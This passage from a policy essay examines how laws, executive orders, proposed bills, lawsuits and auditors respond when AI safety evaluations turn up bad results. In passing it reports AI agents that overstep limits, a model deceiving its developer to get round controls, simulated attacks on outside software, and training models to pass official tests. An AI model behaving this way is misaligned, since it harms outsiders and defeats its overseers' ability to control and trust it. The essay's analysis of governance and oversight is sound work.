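The incidents that summer added to the pressure and broadened the debate from hackers misusing a model to include companies losing control of their own models. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said these issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders. They cited the incidents and accounts from several whistleblowers as reasons for binding federal standards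 and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted models examined before companies use them internally, a stage that testing for public releases would miss.

Many of these groups already favoured regulation, so their letter is mainly evidence of what they thought would persuade senators. But when METR reported in May that companies' internal agents routinely overstepped limits on hard tasks, the political response was much weaker than it was to the break-in two months later. Officials seem to respond most readily to results that show harm to something real, as the Mythos flaws and the break-in both did.

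### What existing laws require after a bad result

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a summary in a database of AI legislation, large developers must publish a safety framework, put it into practice, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

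After a bad test result, SB 53 requires a company to do whatever its own framework promises. If the framework commits the company to withholding any model above some threshold, the company could face a penalty for releasing one. If the framework promises only that senior staff will consider the result, they can consider it and still release the model. Bullock cites Elon Musk's xAI, which complies by publishing a barebones framework that describes its practices in general terms. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

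SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit deception. A company may therefore have to report such deception in real use but not in an alignment evaluation.

New York's RAISE Act was much stronger in its original form, which banned companies from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an independent audit every year. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state removed both provisions. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the Act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

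The RAISE Act creates an office in New York's financial regulator that can write further rules. That office might be able to demand better frameworks than xAI's, but Bullock doubts a state financial agency could regulate software companies in California as rigorously as the federal government could.

The European Union goes further. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the company must reduce the risk before going ahead, which can mean withholding the model or restricting access. As in California, the company writes its own criteria. But Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

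| Law | After a bad result, the company must | Can the government block the model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow its own framework | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follow its own framework and summarise its risk assessments publicly | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | If it signed the Code, reduce the risk to a level it set in advance before going ahead | Yes, but the model does not need approval before launch |

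These laws may still affect which risks a company looks for. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which have no thresholds of their own in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### The American pre-release review

The US federal government had no law allowing it to require approval for a new model, so it started with a voluntary system. The president's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for the classified hacking tests and early government access of up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be covered, and developers can work with officials to choose the first trusted partners. The order rules out using its section on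 the voluntary system to create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had launched both models only days earlier, took them offline for everyone. On 26 June, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 was still unavailable.

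OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to the public that same day. At the administration's request, it instead limited the model to roughly 20 approved customers, although it said the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI received the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July.

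In practice, the government can block a release. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes this as an involuntary system of preapproval. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was choosing who could use new models, but a White House official denied giving approvals (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The legal basis for a permanent system is weak. Just Security, a legal publication, had argued that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme that Congress had not authorised. But the administration did not need a formal scheme to influence OpenAI, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

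The Fable case is probably the fastest example of an outside finding stopping a model, and also one of the most disputed. Bullock writes that a vulnerability in the model motivated the restriction. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risk that wasn't also present in other publicly available models. He told reporters that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the restriction. Officials and outside experts reached opposite conclusions about the model, much as Leicht would have predicted, but this time the officials could act on theirs.

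The decision is harder to interpret because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over military uses of AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticises President Trump, accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate but points out that the same powers would let a president punish one company and favour another.

Publishing the criteria would make such abuse easier to detect. The administration finalised its review framework in August but was still keeping it secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published that day, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could prevent the UK's AI Security Institute from testing those models. Companies had received a briefing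 in August, but Axios reported that they still did not know how long a review would take or who would examine their models.

On 30 September, the White House also announced a joint commitment with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December they agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. Further deadlines, for control standards and board reviews, were set for January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". If the auditors find a serious problem, the accord does not legally require the company to fix it.

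### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three ways to give government control a firmer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft that its sponsors have circulated for comment.

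| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main limit on companies | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

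Hashim and colleagues credit only the SAFE AI Act with directly addressing the pace of AI development. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before public use. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Only one Republican, Maloy, supports the SAFE AI Act. Companies would not face most of its requirements until 18 months after it passed (July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027), although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos within about five months of 2026, so the first models under the full rules could be several generations newer than those that prompted the bill.

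A bill can require testing without clearly requiring companies to act on the results. The FRONTIER Act developed from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Bullock examined in July. Under that draft, the regulator could punish a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it was unclear whether a company that cooperated fully would have to act on the auditor's recommendations. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix this.

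Companies are trying to shape the legislation too. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law.

A power to block releases also depends on the agency's capacity to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal for mandatory testing, warns that the requirement would have little force until the government's testing centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. If five companies each released a leading model every two months, the agency would face 30 models a year. If a thorough test occupied one team for eight weeks, each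 team could test only about six of them. An agency with two teams would have to leave most models untested, test them superficially or make companies wait.

### Suing after the harm

Courts can also make a company respond. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

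The suit can't directly stop the next attack, but the prospect of paying damages may change what companies do in advance. In the earlier invented example, a company that expected to bear only 30 of the 100 in harm had an expected loss of 3, so it would skip safeguards that cost 5. If it expected courts to make it pay for 70, its expected loss would rise to 7, and the safeguards would be cheaper. The SAFE AI Act would add to this pressure by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did.

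Liability could also make test results matter more, since a company that ignored a clear warning would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But this also gives cautious lawyers a reason to discourage tests that might produce alarming results, or at least to keep the findings vague. A legal duty to test would help counter that.

### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator first needs reliable access to the models a company actually uses and to its records of monitoring and past incidents. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, where they would be much harder to shut out than the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on the companies' goodwill.

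Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could not reach a conclusion about its alignment. The 30 days in the executive order are far better, but in Hong and colleagues' trial, novices spent eight weeks in the laboratory before anyone had analysed the data. Studies that long will have to run on earlier models or continue after release. A review before launch can use quicker tests, provided the evaluator can ask for more time when the results are unclear.

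The right to publish matters because an evaluator whose findings stay private can persuade only the company. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its February Risk Report, though it chose not to. A government that tests in secret has a similar problem. If the NSA finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell officials, but other companies and foreign governments have to trust the finding without seeing the evidence. Some details of a working attack should stay secret, but the general method and the conclusion usually don't have to.

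Deciding who should pay is harder. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits, with the AI company choosing and paying its auditor. Bullock expects this to make auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor earns 10 a year from each of five clients and will lose a client if it objects to a release. If passing a dangerous model carries a 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs 100, leniency has an expected cost of 2, while honesty costs 10. If a regulator also checked auditors' work, caught 30% of the lenient auditors and took away their licences, those auditors would lose their entire income of 50. This would raise the expected cost of leniency from 2 to 17, making honesty the better choice.

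The Great American AI Act would have allowed the regulator to license auditors, revoke their licences and write rules about conflicts of interest. These powers matter more than a general requirement for auditors to be competent, which is roughly what the Illinois law contains.

Charitable funding keeps evaluators from depending on the companies for money, but it creates a political problem. Leicht notes that many evaluators share funders with the groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can accuse those groups of creating work for their friends. He would prefer more commercial evaluators, with governments or other bodies that have no stake in the industry deciding what those evaluators test. His proposal and Bullock's concern together suggest that developers could pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose the evaluator.

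Finally, someone has to respond to the evaluator's findings. The AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations. OpenAI published the result and released the model, with no obligation to explain why the result was acceptable. Leicht thinks evaluations should lead to explicit recommendations, ranging from no release to release without limits, and should make clear whether the concern is about the model tested or about where the technology is heading. A neutral body could weigh several evaluators' results and make the recommendation, so that the evaluators don't have to make political judgements.

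A company could then be required to accept the evaluator's recommendation or publish its reasons for rejecting it. This would be weaker than a veto but would help later readers see whether a warning had been right. For the most severe risks, the evaluator's objection could go to a regulator with the power to stop the release.

### Would mandatory tests lock in weak methods?

Tests go out of date faster than laws change. A 2025 law requiring companies to run Cybench would have been nearly useless by April 2026, when Mythos Preview had saturated the test. Companies might also train their models to pass the official test, then use the pass to defend themselves in court.

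The choice of tests could also be unbalanced. Leicht argues that the press and developers favour dramatic demonstrations of ability over careful measurements of how models tend to behave. A law based on popular tests would preserve that preference. The June executive order already does something similar by setting a benchmark only for hacking.

Supporters of mandatory testing reply that a law doesn't have to name any test. In a press release for the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backs the bill, says of attempts to write perfect rules that "freezing them in place won't work." He wants competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Bullock puts more trust in an expert agency that can update detailed rules without a new vote in Congress.

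This reply deals with outdated tests reasonably well, but with more flexibility, competing verifiers may become lenient, and an agency with wide discretion may treat companies unfairly, as critics thought the administration did in June. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure and court review. Those protections would slow the government down, so in an emergency it would probably have to restrict the model first and face review afterwards.

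Weak tests are a problem even without a law, because companies already rely on them and decide for themselves how much to trust the results. But a law can change what happens when a test is inconclusive. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until it was approved, so an inconclusive result would tend to delay its release. If officials instead had to prove danger before intervening, the release would usually go ahead.
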